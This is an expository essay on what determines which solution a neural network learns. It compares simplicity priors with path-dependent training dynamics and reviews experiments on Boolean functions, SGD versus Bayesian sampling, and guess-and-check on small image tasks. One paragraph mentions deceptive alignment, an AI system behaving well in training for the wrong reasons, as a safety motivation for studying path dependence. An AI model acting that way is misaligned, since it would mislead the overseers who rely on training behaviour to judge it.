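# What decides which solution a neural network learns: the order of training or a preference for simplicity

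## Two ways to predict what a network will learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so many different settings fit the examples. These settings give the same outputs on the training examples but can give different outputs on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

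Researchers have tried two ways of predicting which solution a network will learn. One is to compare the finished solutions by how simple they are or how much of the space of possible parameters they take up. The other is to follow training from its start and work out what forms first and what can form after that.

### Parameters, loss and circuits

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep-learning system into an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a loss and a learning rule. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs miss their targets. The standard learning rule is gradient descent:

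θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) denotes all the parameters after t steps, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small step size. The gradient ∇L measures how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, so each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. The initial parameters are also random, and a number called the seed fixes all these random choices. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

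Gradient descent changes a parameter only while the change would lower the loss. Once one part of the network produces the right outputs, the gradient shrinks for every other part that could have learned to produce them. Much of the argument for following training step by step depends on this effect.

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a word that appeared earlier in the text. The term is informal, and Simon and colleagues note that researchers who study the inner workings of networks share no formal definition of a mechanism.

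Two experiments show that the training data alone do not determine which solution a network learns. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 result that networks can fit a standard set of photographs perfectly even after the labels are replaced with random ones, although this takes moderately more computation. Such a network could also memorise the true labels without learning anything general, but in practice it generalises. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which any one of several features was enough to predict the label, so a network could have fitted the training data just as well with a complex feature as with the simplest one. The trained networks used only the simplest. Scrambling all the complex features left their classification perfect, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to about chance.

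### Comparing finished solutions

The main distinction in this subject comes from *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) on the forum LessWrong. They wanted to describe the ways a finished model can depend on the course of its training, and what that dependence would mean for AI safety. For example, it affects the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training for the wrong reasons. They proposed taking two computations that both solve a task and asking which one training is more likely to produce. If a theory can predict the answer from the computations themselves, the inductive bias has a closed form.

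Bayes' rule gives such theories their usual shape. For a candidate function f and a training set S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

The prior P(f) is the probability of f before any data, P(S | f) measures how well f fits the data, and the posterior P(f | S) is the probability of f given the data. Since P(S) is the same for every candidate, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the fit. Mingard and colleagues use the strictest version of fit, which is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The candidates that get every example right therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior.

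The prediction therefore depends on the prior. Mingard and colleagues derive theirs from the network itself. Their P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f. Equivalently, it is the volume of f, the share of parameter space that produces f. A simplicity prior instead directly gives more weight to solutions that are simpler by some chosen measure. Hebbar and Hubinger give three examples of theoretical priors, each of which penalises a different property of the solution.

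The Solomonoff prior gives each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every additional bit halves the weight. The weight of an output is the sum of the weights of all programs that produce it. Counting only the shortest program changes this sum by at most a constant factor, according to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011). No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that programs can approximate it ever more closely.

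The circuit prior penalises the size of the computation, which can be measured by counting its nodes or connections. The speed prior penalises serial runtime, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a prior of this kind. In *The New AI*, he bases it on the fastest description of an object, whereas Solomonoff's prior is based on the shortest. These priors can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders. A three-line program that loops a million times is short but slow, while a huge lookup table is fast but needs a long program and a large circuit. "Simple" therefore has a definite meaning only once we specify what is being penalised, and a closed form may combine several penalties.

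A closed-form account can still predict that the learned solution changes with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) scores each solution by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to encode the training labels with its help. This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, with description length determining the prior. The first term is fixed and the second grows with every example, so a crude shortcut has the lower total on small datasets and a more accurate, more complex rule has the lower total on large ones. The paper reports that, on images of digits with a misleading colour cue, the features the networks relied on changed in the order the scores predicted. The prediction uses the size of the dataset but not the order in which the network learned the features.

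Researchers don't yet know whether any such score holds generally. Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems, noting that researchers widely believe deep networks lean towards simple functions but have described this tendency precisely only in highly specific settings.

### Following training, and an invented example

Hebbar and Hubinger describe the alternative as a procedure that predicts training in stages. One rule predicts which circuits will form in the first tenth of training from the data and the architecture. Another predicts what will form in the next tenth, taking the existing circuits into account, and so on until training ends. Predicting the final model this way requires working through every stage. Hebbar and Hubinger call a training process path-dependent to the extent that the final model's behaviour is sensitive to the details of the run.

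The two accounts can make different predictions, as in this invented example. Suppose rules A and B both label every training example correctly but disagree on some new inputs. Rule A takes 10 bits to describe and rule B takes 14.

A program-length prior gives A a weight of 2^(−10) and the other rule a weight of 2^(−14). Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the posterior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of A. The closed-form account therefore predicts A in about 94% of runs.

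Now follow the training. Let a and b be the strengths of the circuits for A and B, and let the task be solved when a + b = 1. The remaining error is then 1 − a − b. Suppose each circuit grows in proportion to its present strength and to the remaining error, as it would if it consisted of two weights multiplied together, and suppose B's signal in the data is twice as strong:

rate of change of a = a × (1 − a − b)

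rate of change of b = 2b × (1 − a − b)

Both start at 0.001. Dividing one equation by the other shows that B's growth factor is always the square of A's, so when A has grown tenfold, to 0.01, B has grown a hundredfold, to 0.1. Growth stops when the error reaches zero, and at that point b is about 0.97 and a is about 0.03. A would have solved the task on its own, but it needs error to grow, and B removed most of the error while A was still small. The step-by-step account therefore predicts that the network will learn B.

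Adding a penalty for slow growth to the measure of simplicity would correct the closed-form prediction for this run, but the new prediction would fail if training began differently. If the trainer first uses exercises that strengthen only A, until a reaches 0.1, and then proceeds as before, the same equations end with a at about 0.92 and b at about 0.08. The two finished rules are the same in both runs, so any score that depends only on them will give the same prediction for both, and that prediction will be wrong in one of them.

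The defender can give a better reply, that training may not be over. Every setting with a + b = 1 has zero loss, so the noise in SGD, or a mild added pressure towards simplicity, might slowly move the network along that line from B to A. Hebbar and Hubinger's possible reasons for low path dependence include many such low-loss paths, and late reorganisations that wipe out early circuits. Their possible reasons for high path dependence include early features that remove gradients, as B does here, and computations with many sequential parts that are useless until all the parts exist. Experiments are needed to determine which of these mechanisms dominates in a real network.

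### The claims inside "path dependence"

Hebbar and Hubinger were careful to say that their term bundles together several properties, which they suspected of going together but could not prove to do so. In a strongly path-dependent training process:

- Runs that differ only in their seed end in noticeably different models.
- Small changes to the setup, such as two laboratories might make while following the same recipe, alter the result.
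- The outcomes fall into a few distinct clusters, with little in between.
- A run that enters a cluster early stays there, and small nudges away from it fade.
- Inspecting the half-trained model tells you what the final one will be like.
- A modest intervention early in training, such as a few special examples, has lasting effects.
- Circuits that form early survive to the end.
- The inductive bias has no closed form.

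If early properties persist, a developer can check a model's goals at an intermediate checkpoint, while the model is still simple enough to examine, and trust the result later. But two laboratories with slightly different training procedures may then get models that behave differently.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. In the discussion under the post, one commenter offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another took the other side and pointed to a small network trained on toy data. With a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps and none afterwards, the network learned a different boundary between the classes than it did without the penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 further steps. The two then found that they hardly disagreed about the facts. Nearly all random starting points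 might lead to the same outcome, while a simple, deliberate intervention still leads to another. The first commenter would not call that path dependence, since the path makes no difference in ordinary training. A study that varies only the seed can therefore find perfect agreement without showing whether early interventions work.

Two networks can also behave alike while their internal representations differ. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits. Each pair started from identical parameters. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, its partner learned them in the reverse order, and both then trained on the same sequence of mixed batches. Within 10,000 updates, both networks in 16 of the 20 pairs had reached accuracies above 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other.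 Their internal representations still differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, the difference had not shrunk.

It is less clear how much this difference matters. New classifiers trained on the two sets of representations did about equally well once they had 500 labelled examples per digit, so neither network had lost the information it needed. But the matched networks gave different answers on about 3% of test images. Each network is wrong on only 1% to 2% of them, which suggests that they mostly fail on different images. Comparing only their accuracies would have missed this effect of training order.

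The answer therefore depends partly on what researchers choose to compare. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the related point that researchers who average over seeds treat the differences between runs as noise, often without meaning to. They cite work in which random variation near the point where a capability emerges splits models into clusters that generalise differently and use different internal mechanisms.

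Hebbar and Hubinger stayed mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. Robert Kirk suggested in a comment that some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not. Hubinger agreed, and added that developers might therefore be able to choose how path-dependent their training is. That seems right, so we need an argument before applying evidence from one kind of network to another.

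### Why both accounts can hold

The two accounts can both be true, because a rule about what forms next during training may itself favour simple solutions.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show how this can happen. They measure a solution's simplicity by the number of effective units it needs, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, depending on the architecture. Suppose a network with one unit has trained until its gradient is zero. Adding more units with all their weights at zero doesn't change the function the network computes, and the gradient of the wider network is also zero. This point is usually a saddle, because the loss still falls in some directions. Training slows near a saddle, so the loss curve shows a plateau, where the loss barely changes before it drops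 again.

Units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave for a long time as if it were narrow. Starting from very small random weights, it approaches the best solution with one effective unit, stays near it for a while, then moves away and approaches a solution with two. If two effective units are enough to fit the data, training ends there, even though the network has hundreds of units.

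These networks end up with solutions that use few units, so a prior that prefers such solutions can accurately describe the finished networks. It is also accurate to describe their training as a sequence of stages.

The agreement has limits. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles exist for a broad class of architectures, but their analysis of how training moves between them concentrates on two-layer networks with simple units and is partly heuristic. They also note that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages, when the initial weights are different. If a preference depends on the initial weights, the finished solutions alone can't explain it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may just learn whatever patterns are most common in their data, and that common patterns may tend to be simple. This could explain why language models seem to prefer simplicity, matching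 the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of triples.

When the simplest solution is also the quickest to form, both accounts predict the same final model. Researchers can distinguish the accounts by studying cases where the quicker solution is more complex, and by running experiments that change the order of learning but keep the final task the same.

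## Randomly sampled networks on Boolean functions

The best evidence for a closed-form account comes from networks so small that researchers can estimate the prior by counting. They draw the parameters at random and record how often the untrained network computes each function. Then they train the same kind of network and check whether it tends to learn the functions that appeared often.

### From parameters to functions

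Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced this approach in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. A function f that many settings produce has a large volume, P(f).

The test network has seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible input patterns. A function assigns an output to every pattern, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Listing the outputs in a fixed order turns each function into a string of 128 bits. With only two inputs, the string would have four bits, and 0110 would represent the function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

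A network with two hidden layers of 40 units can express almost all of these functions. Some functions came up repeatedly in 10^8 random draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all were equally likely. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of each was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If this pattern holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because 10^8 draws can't measure probabilities much below 10^(−8).

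To find out whether the frequent functions are simple, we need a measure of complexity. The ideal one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, but no computer can calculate it in general. Researchers use Lempel-Ziv complexity instead. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads through a string and builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns in it, so a repetitive string needs few entries. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, define the complexity of a string of n bits as

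K(f) = log₂(n) × (entries reading forwards + entries reading backwards) / 2

For a 128-bit string, each entry adds 7 bits. The two constant strings, all 0s and all 1s, have a complexity of 7, and random strings reach 179. Any of these strings can be written out in full with 128 bits, so the measure overstates the complexity of the most complex ones. But the results don't seem to depend on the choice of measure. In the 2018 experiment, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

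### An upper limit on probability

The measured probabilities fit a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound comes from a theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974. Levin showed that the Solomonoff prior, which is obtained by running random programs, gives each output x a weight within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity. Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis extended the upper bound in this result to many other maps from inputs to outputs.

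It extends because a probable output always has a short description. Anyone who knows the map can compute the probability of every output and assign each output x a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so probable outputs get short codewords. The codeword and a description of the map together specify x. If the map takes few bits to describe, K(x) is therefore at most slightly more than log₂(1/P(x)), and rearranging gives the bound. Neural networks meet this condition because describing an architecture takes far fewer bits than describing most of the functions it can compute.

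The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, and a simple function can fall far below it. For networks with five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found that 10^8 random draws never produced the simple function whose string is 1001 repeated eight times. A map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy the bound. The bound therefore implies that any strong bias must favour simple functions, but not that a network has such a bias.

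The perceptron is a very simple network that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, when a perceptron's weights are random and symmetrically distributed, every possible number of 1s in the output string is equally likely. With seven inputs, there are 128 possible numbers, from 0 to 127, since the all-zero input always gives 0. Only one function has no 1s, so it has a probability of 1/128, while the many functions with 64 ones share a total probability of 1/128. Among functions with the same number of 1s, simpler functions also tend to be more likely. The paper's intuitive explanation is that a complex function usually places more conditions on the parameters than a simple one, and each condition reduces the volume of parameter space that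 produces the function.

### Which architectures favour simple functions

The bias depends on how the network is built. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (*Neural Redshift*, 2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network, evaluated each on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern. One measure was how much of the pattern was high-frequency variation.

ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh units, which squash any value to between −1 and 1, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer, lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised it, and width had no effect.

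Teney and colleagues also built a network that had no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. They suggest that ReLU units and residual connections became popular partly because they favour simple functions. If so, modern networks are biased towards simplicity partly because engineers kept the designs that worked. A closed-form account can allow for this by taking its prior from the architecture, but researchers then have to measure the prior separately for each architecture.

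### How strong the bias has to be

There are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if typical functions lie close to the bound, the probability that a random draw has complexity K is roughly

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When a is 1, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. When a is 0.5, a given function of complexity 100 is 2^30 times less likely than one of complexity 40, but there are 2^60 times as many functions of complexity 100. So a random draw is about a billion times more likely to have complexity 100 than 40.

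A bias toward simple functions does not guarantee that a network will learn one, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. When a is 0.5, any particular simple function is generally likelier than any particular complex one, but nearly every randomly sampled network computes a complex function. Even when a is 1, an untrained network is about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one. For a trained network to end up with a simple function, the bias must be strong enough to offset the number of complex functions, and a simple function must be able to fit the training data.

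Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the simplicity bias to test whether it makes networks generalise. Earlier studies had mostly been unable to do this, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. The researchers used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units and varied the standard deviation of the random initial weights, σ, from 1 to 8. At σ = 1 the bias was about as strong as in ReLU networks, and P(K), the probability of drawing a function of complexity K, varied little with K. They estimated that at σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but most of the functions drawn were complex.

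They then chose a target function, trained each network on 64 of the 128 patterns until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random initialisations. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set of this size, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the remaining patterns. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. The function the σ = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the σ = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

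In another experiment, the researchers used 100 training patterns and discarded every solution above a complexity cap. Raising the cap beyond the target's complexity made the uniform learner steadily worse because it allowed more wrong functions. It made little difference to the networks with σ = 1, which hardly ever produced those functions. In 10,000 samples, the σ = 1 networks produced no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the networks with σ = 8 produced none below about 70.

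Changing σ changes both the prior and where training starts, so someone who follows training step by step would also expect different outcomes, and these results alone don't establish the closed-form account. Stronger evidence is that Mingard and colleagues predicted the distribution of outcomes without following training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all patterns fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied the result by P(K), measured on untrained networks. The products closely matched the distribution of complexities among the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for both values of σ and for targets of different complexity. Using only five functions is a crude approximation, justified mainly by the fact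 that it works, but using one or 50 gave similar predictions.

### Whether SGD samples from the posterior

The Boolean predictions compare levels of complexity, but Mingard and colleagues had already compared the probabilities of individual functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Their main example was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They defined a function by the labels the network gives to 100 test images. About 10^30 such functions are compatible with the training data.

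To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they trained a million networks from random initial parameters. They stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. They couldn't estimate the Bayesian probabilities by drawing parameters at random, since a random network would practically never fit 10,000 images. Instead they used a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, the joint distribution of its outputs approaches a normal distribution, and a formula then gives the distribution conditional on the training labels. They drew a million samples from that. (Other researchers have sampled parameters directly on smaller image tasks.)

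The two methods agreed closely. For functions that appeared often, the two probabilities were usually within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10^(−30). The methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The two probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks that classified clothing and a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

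Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for this agreement. A function's Bayesian probability depends on how much volume it fills, while its SGD probability depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a huge volume will probably have a large basin too. The two probabilities should then agree less when the volumes are closer in size.

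Randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less biased, weakened the agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. Average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Bayesian samples.

The training algorithm's settings also mattered. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, increasing the number of examples in each batch from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The prior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't predict this. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. They think the prior explains why networks generalise at all, while the choice of optimiser explains smaller differences in how well they generalise.

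In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) finds larger disagreements. Mingard reports that the close match requires the weights in every layer but the last to stay near their initial values, as they do in very wide networks with standard settings. The match was weaker for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Overall accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between the trained networks and the Bayesian samples, but the two groups succeeded on different images. The Bayesian samples got two of the images wrong about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained networks. Mingard concludes that the optimiser was learning features that the prior doesn't capture, and that P(f) is not enough to understand generalisation.

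Bayesian samples and trained networks differed in another way when a tanh network had large initial weights (σ = 5). The Bayesian samples misclassified 41.0% of the handwritten digits on average, compared with 9.8% for the trained networks. Mingard's explanation is that training moved each network close to the average of the posterior, where much of the noise in individual samples cancels out.

So the closed-form account does very well on wide networks and easy tasks, and less well once the internal layers change substantially during training. These comparisons varied the random initialisation and the optimiser, but they didn't test the path dependence that might come from deliberately teaching a network one thing before another.

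### From volume to short programs

The experiments so far tested networks on the same kind of input they were trained on. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound that doesn't require this and uses it to compare learning on networks with Solomonoff's prediction by short programs.

Bushnaq's learner starts with a uniform prior over a large box in parameter space. It predicts a label by averaging the predictions of all the settings in the box, sees the true label, updates the weight of every setting by Bayes' rule, and moves on to the next example. Now pick any setting w* that predicts well. Let C be the number of bits needed to locate it, in the sense that a fraction 2^(−C) of the box gives nearly the same predictions as w* on every possible input. "Nearly" means that the logarithms of the probabilities, in base 2, differ by at most ε. After N examples,

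total error of the learner ≤ total error of w* + C + Nε

where error is the expected number of bits of surprise at the true labels.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is the average of the probabilities that all the settings give it. Counting the probability from every setting not close to w* as zero can only lower this average. The remaining settings fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the box, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. Taking logarithms of these two factors shows that the learner loses at most C + Nε bits more than w*. For example, if C is 100 bits and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 110 bits more than w* over 10,000 predictions, or about 0.011 bits per prediction.

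The argument doesn't require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution. A learner could train on outdoor photographs and then move to indoor ones, and the bound would still hold. However, this requires counting settings as close only if they agree with w* on every possible input. The local learning coefficient, a related measure of complexity, requires only that settings do well on average over the training distribution.

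The bound limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Suppose two rules agree on all the training data but disagree on new inputs. Training gives the learner no evidence about which is right, so it may make its mistakes just after the inputs change. The bound guarantees that it will then learn from the new labels without making too many mistakes, but this doesn't help a model that stops learning before people use it.

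A uniform prior over long strings, each treated as a program, favours short programs exponentially, without an explicit penalty on length. If a computation needs only the first 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the other 900 can take any values, so a fraction 2^(−100) of all 1,000-bit strings perform it. Bushnaq shows that a learner using such programs, with limits on time and memory, satisfies a bound of the same form, with program length in place of C. In a network, parameters that can vary without affecting the output correspond to the unused bits.

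It is an open question whether the two learners behave alike. Bushnaq conjectures that a program-based learner can predict almost as well as a network-based one, because a program can simulate a network. The reverse is probably not true for arbitrary architectures, because the proof defines networks loosely enough to include a family of polynomials, which are unlikely to favour short programs. It might be true for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq ran into difficulty trying to prove this, because the unused parameters have to be harmless whatever their values.

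A more basic objection to applying the bound to trained networks is that a solution may fill a large volume and still be hard for gradient descent to reach. The Bayesian learner considers every setting in the box at once, but gradient descent starts at one point and takes small steps. It can reach a good solution only if the loss keeps falling, or nearly so, along some route from that point.

Parity problems show how gradient descent can fail to find a simple rule. Suppose the label depends on whether the number of 1s among ten particular inputs is odd, and those ten are hidden among a hundred. The rule is short, and a little over a hundred random examples are usually enough to identify it by solving linear equations. But a rule that uses only nine of the ten inputs is right on exactly half of random patterns, no better than guessing. Accuracy doesn't improve until all ten inputs are included,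 so the gradient carries almost no information about which inputs matter. A Bayesian learner doesn't need accuracy to improve gradually, because the correct rule is among its hypotheses from the start.

The small Boolean networks give only limited evidence on this point. With five inputs and 16 training patterns, Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks did worse than chance on parity over all the inputs. With seven inputs and 100 training patterns, they generalised well. But the failure could be due to the prior rather than the search, since these networks seem to be biased against parity from the start. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a solution that has a large volume but is hard to reach by training.

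## Gradient training against random sampling on small image tasks

Researchers can measure what gradient descent contributes by replacing it with random guessing. They draw all of a network's parameters at random, check whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and draw again if it doesn't. This procedure, called guess-and-check, finds each function that fits the data with probability proportional to the volume of parameter space that produces it. If SGD starts from the same distribution of parameters and gives different results, the difference must come from how it searches.

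In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess-and-check to argue for the volume hypothesis, which is that most of the parameter space that fits the training data also generalises well. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would find one that generalises well, and the choice of optimiser would matter little.

### Why guessing can generalise

Suppose a randomly drawn network has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, of computing the correct function. Guess-and-check then stops after at most about a million draws on average, because a correct network always fits the training data. It returns an incorrect network only if one fits the data by luck before a correct one is drawn.

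Call a network bad if it misclassifies more than 5% of new examples. It classifies n random examples correctly with a probability below 0.95^n. The chance that guess-and-check returns a bad network is therefore at most

2^20 × 0.95^n ≤ 2^20 × e^(−0.05n)

This falls below 1% when n is at least (20 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.05, or about 370. So 370 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

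*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces this kind of argument to earlier theoretical work. The argument treats the million or so draws as a finite list of candidates and does not involve the number of parameters. Halving the probability of drawing the correct function would require only about 14 more examples. Nobody knows this probability for a realistic task, but the preference of random networks for simple functions suggests that it is not hopelessly small when the correct function is simple.

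Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, replace the unknown probability with the size of a network. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the true function closely enough. Now draw uniformly from all the settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. They prove that the share of new inputs on which the larger network misses by more than a set tolerance is, with high probability, at most of order

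w × d × W × D / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof works because there are a great many ways to build the small network into the large one, so good solutions have a large volume. Earlier proofs mostly required weights from a discrete set. With continuous weights, a single exact copy has no volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the copy still works when every weight changes slightly. They also prove a weaker bound for training data in which an adversary has altered some of the labels.

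Their bound still grows with W and D. It shows that an oversized network doesn't have to generalise terribly, but it doesn't explain why wider networks often generalise better than narrow ones.

### The dispute over two-class tasks

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. The task was to distinguish two classes of image, from either the handwritten digits of MNIST or the photographs of CIFAR-10, using 2 to 32 training examples. A network with this many parameters can classify every training example correctly and still get the test images wrong, but the networks found by guess-and-check had test accuracies close to those of networks trained with SGD.

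Chiang and colleagues compared networks only with others that had a similar loss, computed after normalising the weights. They normalised because multiplying a ReLU network's weights by ten doesn't change which class it picks, but makes it more confident and so lowers the loss on examples it already gets right. In a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the grouping by loss, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

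Chiang and colleagues couldn't use guess-and-check on much larger training sets. A function that assigns two labels at random fits 32 examples with a probability of 2^(−32), or about one in four billion. With ten classes and 30 examples, the probability is 10^(−30). Random networks do better than this on simple tasks, but the number that must be sampled still rises very quickly as examples are added. On larger training sets, they used other methods that don't compute gradients, such as changing one parameter at a time. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues noted that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that improves a network in small steps doesn't sample at random from the networks that fit.

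Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to a poor choice of initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then practically stops, with some examples still close to the boundary between the classes.

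Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets to tell 0 from 7 using 16 examples. With the original initialisation, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. This change didn't improve guess-and-check, because the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect which class the network picks.

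Random sampling explains a good deal, since its 82.8% accuracy is far above the 50% expected by chance. But gradient training reduced the error from about 17% to about 4%, which is hard to call a secondary effect. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training example correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on the test images, to about the same level as ordinary SGD. If most networks that fit the training data were good solutions, further training should have improved them little.

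Peleg and Hein also tested the hypothesis on networks with similar losses, which are arguably the only networks it was ever about. They stopped well-initialised SGD after one pass through the data, when its normalised losses were comparable to those of guess-and-check. SGD still had better average test accuracy at a given loss. Peleg and Hein also objected that the normalisation doesn't allow a fair comparison between networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues had found that wider random networks generalised better at a given normalised loss. When Peleg and Hein instead normalised by how sharply the output changes with the input, wider random networks generalised worse.

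Measured by average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on either normalisation, widening the network helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm. These results are for very small training sets, and the pattern differs in some matrix problems, where guess-and-check provably gets worse with width and better with depth.

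### Counting the networks that fit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found support for the volume hypothesis on larger training sets. They used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Their tasks included classification and regression (predicting a number instead of a class). Among parameter settings with low training loss, the most common kind generally performed at least as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was smaller in wider networks and, as Pakman and colleagues point out, disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough.

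Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. A network with N weights then has exactly 2^N settings, and the volume of a solution is just a count. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Nobody can check all 2^75,958 settings of their smallest network, but the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a physical system at each energy, can estimate the relative sizes of these counts:

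1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a tally of visits to zero, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by f, and add one to that pair's tally.
5. Once every pair's tally is close to the average (typically at least 80% of it), reset the tallies and replace f with its square root.
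6. Repeat from step 2 until f is almost exactly 1.

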